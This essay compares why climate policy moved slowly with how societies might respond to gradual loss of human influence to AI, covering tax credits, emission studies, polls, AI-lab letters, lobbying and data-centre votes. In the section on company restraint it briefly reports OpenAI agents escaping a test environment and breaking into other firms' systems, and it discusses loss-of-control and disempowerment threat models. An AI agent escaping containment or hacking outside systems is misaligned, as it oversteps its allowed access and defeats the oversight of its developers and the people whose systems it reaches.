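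Political support for the US clean energy tax credits protected only some of them. In March 2025, 21 Republicans in the House of Representatives signed a letter defending the credits. A few months later, nearly all of those Republicans voted for a budget law that ended or shortened many of the credits. President Trump signed it on 4 July.

| Tax credit | What the 2025 law did |
|---|---|
| Electric cars | Ended it on 30 September 2025 |
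| Home solar panels and heat pumps | Ended it on 31 December 2025 |
| Wind and solar farms | Kept it only for projects begun by 4 July 2026 or finished by the end of 2027 |
| Grid batteries, nuclear and geothermal power | Kept it in full for projects begun by the end of 2033 |
| Carbon capture | Kept it, and raised it for some uses |
| Clean-energy factories | Mostly kept it into the early 2030s, but only until 2027 for wind turbine parts |

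The law also added restrictions on projects with close ties to China.

Most of the credits that survived had supporters outside the climate movement. Oil companies can use captured carbon dioxide to force more oil out of the ground, utilities own the nuclear plants, and politicians in both parties wanted factories to compete with China's. Wind power had no such protection from Trump, who has disliked it for years. Republicans also needed money to extend tax cuts, and cutting the clean-energy credits saved about $500 billion over ten years.

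Policy feedback did have some effect on the wind and solar credits. The House had voted to deny them to projects that didn't begin within 60 days. Republican senators from Alaska and Iowa, which gets more than half of its electricity from wind, helped extend the deadline to a year. The same spring, three bills to restrict wind and solar died in the Republican-controlled legislature of Texas, which produces more wind power than any other state. Landowners and school districts there had been receiving money from wind farms for many years.

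Time may explain the difference, because Congress changed the Inflation Reduction Act less than three years after passing it, when many of the promised factories had not opened. The credits also went mainly to companies, so a worker in a new battery plant might not connect the job with the law. Most of the Republicans with factories in their districts had more to fear from a challenger backed by Trump than from a disappointed battery company. Sequencing can't work if the next government removes the first step before it has created many supporters.

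### Which of 1,500 policies cut emissions

Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, looked for the policies that had worked best among about 1,500 that 41 countries adopted or tightened between 1998 and 2022. They first used a computer to search for sudden falls in emissions from each country's buildings, electricity, industry and transport that income, population, weather and trends in comparable countries could not explain. They then checked which policies had changed at about the same time.

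They found 69 large falls and matched 63 of them to at least one policy. The average fall was 19%, and together they totalled between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. About 70% of the matched falls followed two or more policies. Emissions from buildings, for example, fell by 32% when governments combined bans on fossil-fuel heating and similar phase-outs with other measures, but by only 13% when they used the phase-outs alone.

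Combinations of policies often worked because they included pricing, which in this study covers carbon and fuel taxes, emissions trading and cuts to fossil fuel subsidies. Taxes were the only measure that worked about as well alone as in combination. Britain set a minimum carbon price for power stations in 2013, while also supporting renewables and announcing an end to coal power. Its emissions from electricity fell sharply in 2015 and 2016. In developing countries, no carbon price produced a large fall in emissions from electricity. OECD's *What works* (2025) attributes this partly to prices that were too low. Subsidies did better there, as the sequencing theory predicts for countries at an early stage, but this evidence comes from only a handful of cases.

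The match between policies and falls in emissions is weaker evidence than it looks. The 1,500 policies come to about nine for each country and sector over 25 years, so some policy would often have changed around the time of a fall by chance. The method also can't detect what may be the most important effect of subsidies. German tariffs helped to make solar panels cheap everywhere, including in the countries that Stechemesser and colleagues used for comparison, and a benefit that reaches every country gradually does not show up as a sudden fall in one of them. The study is therefore better evidence that a carbon price helps to cut emissions at home than that subsidies achieve little.

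### Adding to fossil fuels or replacing them

Clean energy helps the climate only if people burn less fossil fuel than they otherwise would. For years, electricity demand grew faster than wind and solar, so both clean and fossil generation rose (Voronoi, 2026). In 2025, solar generation grew by 636 terawatt-hours, but nearly all of that increase met new demand, and fossil generation fell by only 38 terawatt-hours, or 0.2%.

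*Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for 'first time ever'* (Lempriere, 2026) reports that Ember considers this the first fall in fossil generation caused by a structural shift rather than an economic crisis or another one-off event. Fossil generation fell in both China and India, which had contributed most to its growth. But one year is limited evidence, and India also had good rainfall for its dams and unusually slow growth in demand. Electricity is also only part of the energy system, and the world's total carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still rose in 2025.

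IRENA estimates that renewables avoided 8.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that year. That is almost 0.8 tonnes for every megawatt-hour of renewable electricity in the world, so the agency seems to assume that fossil plants would have supplied all of it, including the output of dams built before climate policy existed. People might have used less electricity if it had been more expensive. But China and India would hardly have gone without all the electricity they now get from the sun and wind, so much of the saving is probably real.

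Other sectors have no equivalent of the solar panel. Most new steel still comes from furnaces that burn coal, and making it with hydrogen costs considerably more. Cleaner jet fuel costs at least twice as much as ordinary jet fuel. Cattle produce methane when they digest grass, and mass production can't change that. Some of these sectors may still follow solar's path. Nemet thinks machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air could too, because companies can build them in small units and improve each generation. But a government would still need to pay for expensive early versions, as Germany did for solar, and unlike solar panels, the machines produce nothing that most customers want to buy.

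### When the American credits run out

The end of the US tax credits for wind and solar will help show whether these technologies still need political support. Projects begun by July 2026 generally have until the end of 2030 to finish, so construction before then will reveal little. If developers keep building at a similar rate afterwards, low cost is enough without the credits. A collapse in construction would suggest that clean power still depends on policy, unless high interest rates or hostile permitting decisions caused it. Researchers could check this by comparing states with similar wind and sunshine but different rules.

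Researchers could test policy feedback separately by comparing districts that won a battery or solar factory with the runners-up. Companies choosing a site for a large factory often reject another at the last moment, and the two places tend to be alike. The comparison would look at how voters and their representatives behaved, starting several years after the factory opened. If the winning districts were no more likely to defend clean-energy policy, the hope behind the Inflation Reduction Act was mistaken and not just cut short.

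The best global evidence will come from coal and gas generation in a year when electricity demand grows quickly and poor rainfall limits hydropower. If fossil generation falls even then, in countries where few voters put climate change first, cheap technology will have achieved a cut that decades of rising awareness did not. That cut would still have begun with subsidies that a small number of worried people fought for.

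## Which explanations carry over to AI-driven loss of influence

Solar power spread partly because it saved its buyers money, whatever they thought about the climate. With AI, private gain may work against the common interest. A company that replaces staff with AI cuts its costs, but if most companies and governments do the same, people may lose much of their influence over economies, states and culture. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen without a sudden AI takeover.

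The explanations for slow climate policy suggest how people might respond if they learned that AI could reduce their influence. The evidence on AI is much more limited, though, and most of it concerns a related problem, that companies may build systems they can't control.

### Why societies need people, and what happens if they don't

Kulveit and colleagues think societies serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because companies and governments need people. Workers have received about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of output, so most businesses depend on people as both workers and customers. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives it a reason to educate people and limits how badly it can treat them. Even harmful ideas survive only if they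 have living followers, and those that destroyed their communities tended to die out.

AI could remove these needs. If it does most work more cheaply than people can, most people lose their wages and, with them, their power as customers. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages rise at first, then collapse before AI has taken over every task. A government that taxes AI companies instead of workers has less reason to keep its citizens productive or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to a *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its people. Human soldiers and police officers sometimes refuse orders, but automated ones might not. AI systems could also make much of what people read and watch, and ideas might then spread because they suit those systems, even if they harm people.

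Kulveit and colleagues argue that we can't count on the state to protect people from the economy, or on voters to keep the state in check, because the economy can influence the state, and the state can influence voters, just as easily. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which helps them replace more people. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If the government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people depend for that income on a state that no longer needs them.

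Companies, officials and consumers could bring about this loss of influence by following ordinary incentives, even if no AI system plotted against anyone. In the milder version, people still live comfortably but decide less and less. In the worst version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would "not necessarily" notice AI-driven loss of influence and coordinate to stop it. People would have to resist through their votes, wages and public debate, all of which AI would be weakening.

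The argument that governments will respond less to people once the economy doesn't need their work is a forecast, and nobody has seen such an economy. Two existing cases give reason to doubt it. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments court them because they vote, and Norway remains a democracy even though it earns a great deal from oil. A supporter of the argument could answer that the state still needs the workers who support those pensioners, and that Norway was a democracy long before it found oil. Institutions can evidently survive some loss of dependence on citizens, but we don't know how much.

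### What people believe about AI

Americans are worried about AI in general. In an AP-NORC poll from autumn 2026, 64% said it was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, though people worried much more about humans using AI to harm others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most want to slow AI development without stopping it.

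People outside the United States seem less worried about AI. Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed in 2025, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 50% in the United States.

None of this shows that people believe in gradual disempowerment. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, distinguish losing control of an AI system from losing the ability to get what we want from the world. A person who wants AI "under human control" may be thinking of a rogue machine, and might be quite happy with an obedient one that does everybody's job. Fear of unemployment comes closer to that belief, but someone can fear losing a salary without expecting the government to stop responding to citizens. A 2025 Pew finding on culture comes closer still, with half of Americans saying AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

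Awareness of AI-driven loss of influence is probably much lower than awareness of climate change, although this is inferred from survey questions about other topics. The high figures may also overstate how much priority people give each goal, because AP-NORC let them rate each one separately. That format also makes climate change look more pressing.

### Why companies and countries don't hold back

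Keeping people in charge is not always a public good in the way a stable climate is. If a country insists on human judges and police officers, its own citizens get most of the benefit. A government that cares only about its own citizens might therefore do it whatever other countries did, though rivalry with them can still prevent it.

Suppose two countries could each adopt such a rule, which would cost $40 in lost output and bring $60 of benefits at home. A country that adopts it alone also loses $30 because its rival pulls ahead, so it ends up $10 worse off. If both adopt it, neither falls behind and each gains $20. A country that cheats on a deal to adopt the rule gives up that $20 but pulls ahead of its rival. If pulling ahead is worth $30, each country does better by cheating, as in the ten-country climate example, but if it is worth nothing, each will keep the rule as long as the other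 does.

Kulveit and colleagues expect the same rivalry among companies, because those that keep strict human oversight may lose business to those that don't. They also warn that if only some countries limit AI, the most powerful economies may be the ones where people have the least influence. They therefore see such limits mostly as stopgaps unless countries coordinate.

The best evidence of this pressure comes from people who build AI. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public letter. They warned that once AI automated AI research, it might advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They wrote that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The signatories included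 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, the same model that economists apply to the climate.

The signatories asked for the means to slow down if necessary, which is easier to support than slowing down now. OpenAI endorsed the idea in similar terms. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

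Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that companies must slow the pace at which they improve it. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances.
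3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei wrote that the other two required coordination. A free-riding country does much the same when it makes the cheap emissions cuts on its own and leaves the expensive ones until others join.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed with Amodei on the day he published the essay. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued those three companies and Anthropic. They argue that an agreement among rivals to progress more slowly is illegal and makes subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They do not object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026) or to companies asking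 for regulation.

Whatever its merits, the suit shows that competition law, which prohibits certain agreements between rival companies, is an obstacle that countries negotiating a climate treaty don't face. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company didn't need to wait for one.

The White House offered a much weaker agreement. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page accord that President Trump called "morally binding" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, but leaves the companies to police themselves. Barrett's model of treaties predicts this sort of outcome, since nearly everyone will join an agreement that requires little more than they would do anyway.

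Companies may also exaggerate how trapped they are. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, objected that they don't need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He has a point, since OpenAI paused training on its own after its AI agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into at least two other companies' systems. It paused again in September after a second escape. Competition evidently allows short pauses after an embarrassing accident, but nobody has tried a long slowdown, which would hurt a company far more.

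There is less evidence about countries. Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage, according to Ortutay and Sanders. That may be his real reason, or he may want rapid AI development anyway and be using China to justify it, as some American senators used China and India to justify opposing the Kyoto Protocol. Voters seem less concerned about competing with China than he is. Slightly under half told AP-NORC that it was highly important, far fewer than said so about human control.

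Even a successful slowdown at the leading companies would not prevent gradual disempowerment, because employers could keep replacing people with the models they already have. The letter and the essays show that AI developers find collective restraint hard. It is reasonable to infer, though these sources do not show, that millions of employers, officials and consumers would find it even harder.

### What the AI industry spent on politics

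AI companies are few, rich and affected by the same laws, so Olson's theory predicts that they will organise. In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a campaign fund with more than $100 million to support politicians who favour light regulation. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta set up its own campaign funds.

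The AI industry is divided, as American utilities were over the 2009 climate bill. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that by December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (Political Wire, 2026) suggests they may simply want rules that keep out new competitors. Some companies that joined the coalition for American climate legislation seem to have had similarly mixed motives, so we can't infer from a company's public request for regulation which rules it would accept.

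It is hard to tell what this money achieved in the November 2026 midterms. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres had become an issue in major races, but Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so the results are a poor test of what the money could do in a closer year.

Opponents of regulation don't have to win elections if they can keep bills from passing. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, judged in September that agreement on federal AI rules was almost unimaginable that year. But this is hard to attribute to lobbying, because several of the largest companies were asking for rules and the president was refusing them. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports that politicians had come to see AI leaders as a liability, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the industry controls them. The repeal of American climate rules is also hard to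 explain by industry lobbying alone, for much the same reason.

The theory may work better for gradual disempowerment than for the safety rules that Congress is now considering. A law to slow the replacement of workers would affect nearly every large employer, including those with no particular view on rogue AI. It would also affect shareholders. According to Axios, about 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and a record one-third of American wealth is in those shares. Ordinary savers with pension funds could therefore lose money even if the law protected their jobs.

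The opposition would probably grow stronger with time, because companies that replace people would have more money to spend on politics. Colgan and colleagues expect the reverse in climate politics, where each successful policy weakens the coal industry. Nobody has yet proposed a law strict enough to test the prediction about AI.

### Gains now and losses later

AI offers large benefits soon. According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Amodei thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his company has told investors to expect a $30 trillion market. Any loss of influence would come later and gradually. If wages rise at first, as in Kulveit and colleagues' model, workers would have little reason to complain until it was nearly too late to bargain.

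The economists' argument over discount rates matters less for AI-driven loss of influence than for climate change, because the loss may come much sooner. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a loss 20 years away keeps about two-thirds of its weight, compared with 14% for one a century away. An official who accepted that the danger was real could hardly use discounting to dismiss it.

Politicians' short terms are a bigger problem. The self-interested leader in the earlier example, who has an even chance of losing each election, gives a loss 20 years away about 3% of its full weight and a loss five years away about 42%. So this explanation depends heavily on how fast AI spreads through the economy, which experts dispute. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, quotes the economist Daron Acemoglu, a sceptic about AI's effect on productivity, as saying that AI will probably displace 10% of jobs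 within ten years. That would be painful and politically important, but the economy would still need most workers.

Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* describes a dilemma that the scholar David Collingridge identified about 50 years ago. A new technology is easy to control while nobody knows what harm it will do, but by the time the harm is clear, control has become slow and expensive. Even a government that discounts the future very little might therefore wait, because acting early would mean giving up known benefits to prevent a loss it can't yet measure.

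All of this is reasoning from incentives. Researchers have tested how voters treat long-term spending on pensions and disasters, and they could use similar experiments to find out whether people would give up higher incomes today to keep their influence in 2045.

### Developers, investors and users

People who build AI have strong financial reasons to believe it will go well. Guggenheim reported in July that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic would soon be worth tens of millions of dollars, and some billions. Amodei has described the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap", according to Quartz.

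More than a thousand people building AI have publicly warned about what they are building, so simple denial is not the main problem among them. Motivated reasoning could take a subtler form, in which people accept the danger but conclude that their own company should carry on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a careful company can draw its rivals towards safer practices, especially if it leads, and that halting AI development would be neither feasible nor desirable. He may be right, and he acknowledges that a leading company also speeds up the race. But the income of his company, Anthropic, depends on this conclusion, and outsiders can't tell how much that influenced him.

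It is also hard to tell why executives ignore warnings. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives disregarded internal safety concerns months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The executives may have persuaded themselves that the warnings were wrong, or they may have believed them and decided to take the risk.

Investors hardly need to deceive themselves about the risks of AI. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Buying the shares despite that warning is closer to free-riding than to denial, because someone who refuses to buy them gives up the profit and leaves the risk almost unchanged.

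Users have less money at stake, but many find AI useful and some are attached to it. Kulveit and colleagues note that people with AI partners are already trying to reduce the stigma. A frequent user might prefer not to believe that a helpful chatbot is part of a larger problem, just as the residents of Bygdaby preferred not to discuss the warm winter. Researchers could test this by adapting the $20 climate experiment, offering some people a free AI subscription and seeing whether those people then played down the risks.

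Partisan division, an important part of the climate explanation, is largely missing from AI so far. Ortutay and Sanders report that worry about AI crosses party lines and that few Americans think either party handles it better, so people don't risk losing their friends by taking the wrong side. This could change quickly. Republicans and Democrats also held similar views on global warming in the late 1990s, before their leaders moved apart. Trump is now strongly identified with rapid AI development.

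### Do people know that others are worried?

To find out whether people underestimate how many others worry about AI, researchers have to ask them to guess what others think, which ordinary opinion polls don't do. In climate research, such guesses were far too low. They may be too low for AI as well, if only because people tend to guess close to 50% whatever the topic.

Something similar may have happened inside AI companies. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the July letter partly because it would help "establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. The number of signatures rose from 1,171 to 1,324 within days, according to Willison (2026). Some of the later signatories may have held back until they saw how many colleagues agreed, but others may have heard about the letter late.

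Even if people underestimate how concerned others are about AI, correcting them might not achieve much. Climate researchers found that people accepted the true figures but mostly behaved as before.

### Ranking the explanations

| Rank | Explanation | Evidence about AI | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Free-riding and rivalry | Moderate: developers describe the pressure, and Anthropic left the costliest steps to joint action | That employers and governments face the same pressure when they replace people |
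| 2 | Organised opposition | Moderate on spending, weak on its effects | That employers and shareholders would fight limits on replacing people |
| 3 | Discounting | Weak: gains are arriving before most losses | That voters and politicians would neglect a loss of influence they expected |
| 4 | Motivated reasoning | Weak: the financial motives are clear, their effect on beliefs is not | Nearly all of it |
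| 5 | Misjudged support | Almost none | All of it |

Rivalry comes first because it would continue even if everyone understood the problem. An employer who agreed with *Gradual Disempowerment* would still lose customers to competitors that cut prices by replacing workers with AI. Organised opposition would also continue, but the largest AI companies disagree about regulation, and the employers who might unite against limits on replacing people have not yet had to take a position.

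The ranking of the first two explanations could change if the US government gave AI companies the legal protection they need to slow down together. If they then slowed down, that would mean rivalry had been the main obstacle, but if they found new reasons to continue, it would seem more likely that they had wanted to continue all along.

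## Where the comparison with AI fails

The explanations for slow climate policy apply to AI only where the two problems are alike. Most of the important differences make AI-driven loss of influence harder to act on than climate change, but a few make it easier.

### No agreed unit and no consensus

Scientists measure warming in degrees and emissions in tonnes, so governments could set a limit of 2°C, compare one country's cuts with another's and charge for each tonne. People's influence over an economy, a state or a culture has no agreed unit. Researchers could track workers' share of national income, but it might fall because of monopolies or foreign competition, and it doesn't show whether a government listens to its citizens. Counting decisions doesn't work well either. If an AI system drafted every law and legislators approved 99% of the drafts, that figure wouldn't show whether they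 agreed with the drafts or had stopped reading them.

Loss of influence has no unit of measurement, so countries can't write a limit on it into a treaty or tell when another country has exceeded that limit. They would know even less than the groups in the threshold experiments, which usually failed to prevent a disaster if they knew only roughly how much they had to contribute.

Climate scientists also agree on what is causing the warming, while researchers still dispute whether gradual disempowerment is likely. The Ethics Centre, an Australian non-profit, contrasts the IPCC, the Paris Agreement and Australia's compulsory climate reporting with a handful of underfunded AI safety institutes. That comparison concerns the loss of control over highly capable AI systems, and a slow loss of influence to obedient systems probably gets even less official attention.

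Scientific consensus may matter less than it seems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists clear scientific agreement among the conditions that made the ozone treaty work, along with alternative technologies and help for poorer countries. But governments signed that treaty before the science was settled, and much firmer agreement about the climate has not produced enough action. The lack of consensus on AI mainly helps opponents of regulation, because an AI company can truthfully say that experts disagree, whereas Exxon cast doubt on projections its own scientists had made.

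### The case against gradual disempowerment

Some of those experts think the argument overlooks most of the ways people respond when a technology threatens them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback loop makes matters worse in the account by Kulveit and colleagues and in a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. For example, AI profits pay for lobbying, which leads to more AI. He thinks societies would also push back.

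The comparison fails partly because people react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. A rumour can start a run on a sound bank, and fear of AI could similarly produce strict limits before AI has taken many jobs. Jedlička's "social singularity" is the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI's development. Workers may also organise, as American screenwriters did when they demanded rules on AI in their 2023 strike. Many of the jobs now at risk belong to skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than workers in earlier waves of automation. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's Communist Party keeps tighter control of the country's economy.

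If Jedlička is right, action on AI may be easier than the climate record suggests, because a threat to people's jobs and freedom provokes them more than slow warming does. His historical examples include English textile workers, who broke machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers, who did the same in the 1830s, but he acknowledges that the direct effects were often short-lived. The economy also could not run without those workers. He expects some people to take AI's side because they earn their living from it or have grown attached to it. He also accepts that gradual disempowerment could proceed for a long time, much as those who warn of it describe, before unrest suddenly broke out. By then it might be too late for the unrest to succeed.

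Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that AI will change society as fast as many people expect. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but people and organisations to adapt to it much more slowly. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but companies will still need years of clinical trials to test the drugs. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended work. When they asked AI agents to do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

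Slow adoption would give people longer to notice a loss of influence and respond to it. It wouldn't necessarily change the outcome, since a country could lose the same influence over forty years instead of ten. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. Electricity transformed the economy without making people unnecessary, because they moved to work that machines couldn't do. The comparison depends on whether AI will leave enough work of that kind.

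Kapoor and colleagues also don't want to keep every obstacle to AI. They agree that slowing change can give people more time, but criticise bans on AI legal advice and resistance to self-driving cars. Such obstacles may well cost the public money, but they also help keep the economy dependent on people. Someone worried about gradual disempowerment might therefore defend a rule that Kapoor and colleagues would like to relax.

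### Losing the means to object

Climate change does little harm to the tools people would use against it. A flood may ruin a town, but its residents can still vote, strike and march afterwards. A loss of influence to AI would weaken those tools, as Kulveit and colleagues warn.

Delay is therefore more harmful with AI than with climate change. Suppose a reform that protects people's influence needs 50 units of political strength to pass, and that people start with 100 units but lose 10% a year. After six years they have 53 and can still pass the reform. After seven they have 48 and can't, even if they all want it by then. If people wait seven years to demand emissions cuts, the cuts become steeper and more expensive, but they still have as many votes as before. Real influence would not shrink so smoothly, and people might keep more of it than the example assumes, because the right to vote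 doesn't depend on having a job.

This undermines one reason people find the climate record encouraging. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* describes decades of small steps, from the first World Climate Conference in 1979 to solar power that costs less than coal. Progress over forty years is possible only if campaigners keep their influence throughout.

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), an essay on a personal website, makes a related argument about a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental work as well as people can. It ranks the long-run outcomes for each of two players from 1 (worst) to 4 (best):

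| What the players do | Climate change: value to you | AGI: value to you |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 3 |
| You go ahead and the other holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Both go ahead | 2 | 2 |
| You hold back and the other goes ahead | 1 | 1 |

On this view, climate damage eventually becomes so bad that a stable climate is worth more than anything a country could gain by polluting. A country that expects others to cut emissions will then want to cut its own. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, and trust is enough to solve it. In a race to AGI, by contrast, a player who expects the other to hold back still does better by going ahead. The prize doesn't shrink as the players compete for it, and the winner may never have to face the other again.

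The essay is probably too optimistic about the climate. In the ten-country example, where cutting a tonne costs $40, the damage from each tonne would have to rise from $100 to more than $400 before a country gained by cutting emissions on its own. The essay's description of AI also fits a sudden race better than a gradual loss of influence, which would come from many small decisions over years. The slower pace, and visible results such as redundancies from some of those decisions, should make cooperation easier.

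However, the essay's solution would not help much with a gradual loss of influence. Developers would have a selfish reason to stop if they saw evidence that whoever won the race would probably lose control of the AI they had built. An employer who replaces staff with an obedient AI system has no such reason, because the replacement does save money.

### Is there a counterpart to solar power?

Falling prices helped the climate by making solar panels worth buying even apart from their climate benefits, whereas falling AI prices make it more profitable to replace people.

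The price of AI has fallen much faster than that of solar panels. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of work by the research group Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or thirteenfold a year. For example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a roughly 700-fold drop. The price of solar panels took 43 years to fall by a factor of 280.

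The cost of a given level of AI performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but less than fivefold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye also warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that when the organization tried six models on its own staff's work in November 2026, none met its standard for an employee.

An employer also has to pay someone to check the results. Suppose a person does a task for $50, while AI does it for $10 and a colleague then spends $45 worth of time correcting it. The employer keeps the person, because using AI costs $55 in total. If the AI becomes 13 times cheaper, the total falls to just under $46, and the employer switches. The next thirteenfold fall saves only another 71 cents, because nearly all of the remaining cost is the colleague's time. After that, further price cuts hardly affect the colleague's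 job, which depends on how reliable AI becomes.

A counterpart to solar power would be a technology that made it more profitable to keep people in charge than to replace them. Software that made a skilled worker using AI much better than AI alone would qualify, though chess suggests that this advantage may not last. For some years after computers overtook the best human players, a person working with a computer could still beat a computer alone, but today's programs gain little from human help.

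Another candidate is AI that works for citizens, for example by reading every bill before a legislature and telling people which ones affect them. This would cost almost nothing at current prices. But companies can use equally cheap AI to draft amendments and lobby legislators, and they can afford more of it. Unlike solar panels, which take business away from coal, AI for citizens takes none away from the AI that replaces them.

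Solar power also created companies with an interest in defending climate policy. The nearest equivalent for AI may be the professions. If the law requires a human doctor to sign a prescription or a human judge to pass sentence, doctors and judges will fight to keep the requirement. But such rules raise prices, and they become harder to justify to patients and defendants as AI improves.

### Voters against data centres

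Visible harms favour restraint with AI, at least for now. When a carbon tax makes petrol more expensive, voters blame the policy. With AI, many of the harms people notice come from the technology itself, and people can demand a policy to stop it.

*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that 41 local ballot measures in the US elections of 3 November 2026 concerned data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. Voters supported restrictions or bans in all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four communities there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five banned them altogether. In a poll the month before, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new ones. All seven measures in Illinois also went against the industry.

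The issue also featured in statewide races. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes how Texas Democrats campaigned against a sales tax exemption for data centres that may cost the state about $3.3 billion. James Talarico, who wants to end the exemption, won a seat in the US Senate. Gina Hinojosa, who had called for a halt to construction until legislators could pass restrictions, was elected governor. Democrats did well across the country, so data centres may have had little to do with either victory.

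Few of these voters were trying to protect human influence over society. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists energy bills, land use, local control and the economic impact of AI among their concerns. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasises utility costs and pollution, which Black environmental campaigners had been fighting for years. This could be an advantage, since people will restrain AI without accepting a disputed theory about the future, in much the same way that solar buyers helped the climate.

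But local ballot measures do little about the loss of influence. A company that can't build in one town can build in another, and an accountant in Ohio can lose work to a computer in any state. The votes also overstate national opposition, because such measures tend to appear where residents are already angry.

Developers may be able to buy off the opposition too. Resources, a magazine about energy and environmental policy, reports an estimate that local opposition has stopped or delayed about $156 billion of data centre investment. It advises developers to hire locally and avoid large tax breaks, and cites a solar farm in Indiana that met strong opposition at first but now pays millions of dollars in property taxes and rent. Benefits like these can protect a climate policy from a backlash. If they worked equally well for data centres, they would remove people's most immediate reason to resist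 AI while employers kept replacing staff.

A law that really limited AI would also have visible drawbacks. If AI gives people cheap legal advice, quicker diagnoses or better tutors, restricting it would take away something voters use every day. The November results come from a period when many people could see the data centre more clearly than the benefits. Limits may become less popular as people come to depend on AI, much as petrol taxes are hard to raise where everyone drives.

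### A few builders and many users

Billions of people burn fuel or eat beef, but only a handful of companies can build the most advanced AI. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. It also estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has just 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. Governments can find sites this large and count the specialised chips they use, which few companies can make. The ozone treaty also benefited from a small number of producers.

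*The AI Risk Spectrum* takes the opposite view and lists AI's more diverse actors among the reasons it is harder to govern than the climate. Both descriptions are accurate, but they apply to different groups. A few companies build advanced AI, and millions of employers, officials and consumers decide what to use it for. Regulators could slow these companies fairly easily if governments agreed. They would find it much harder to stop a hospital or a tax office from relying on models that already exist, and falling prices quickly make last year's best performance affordable to everyone.

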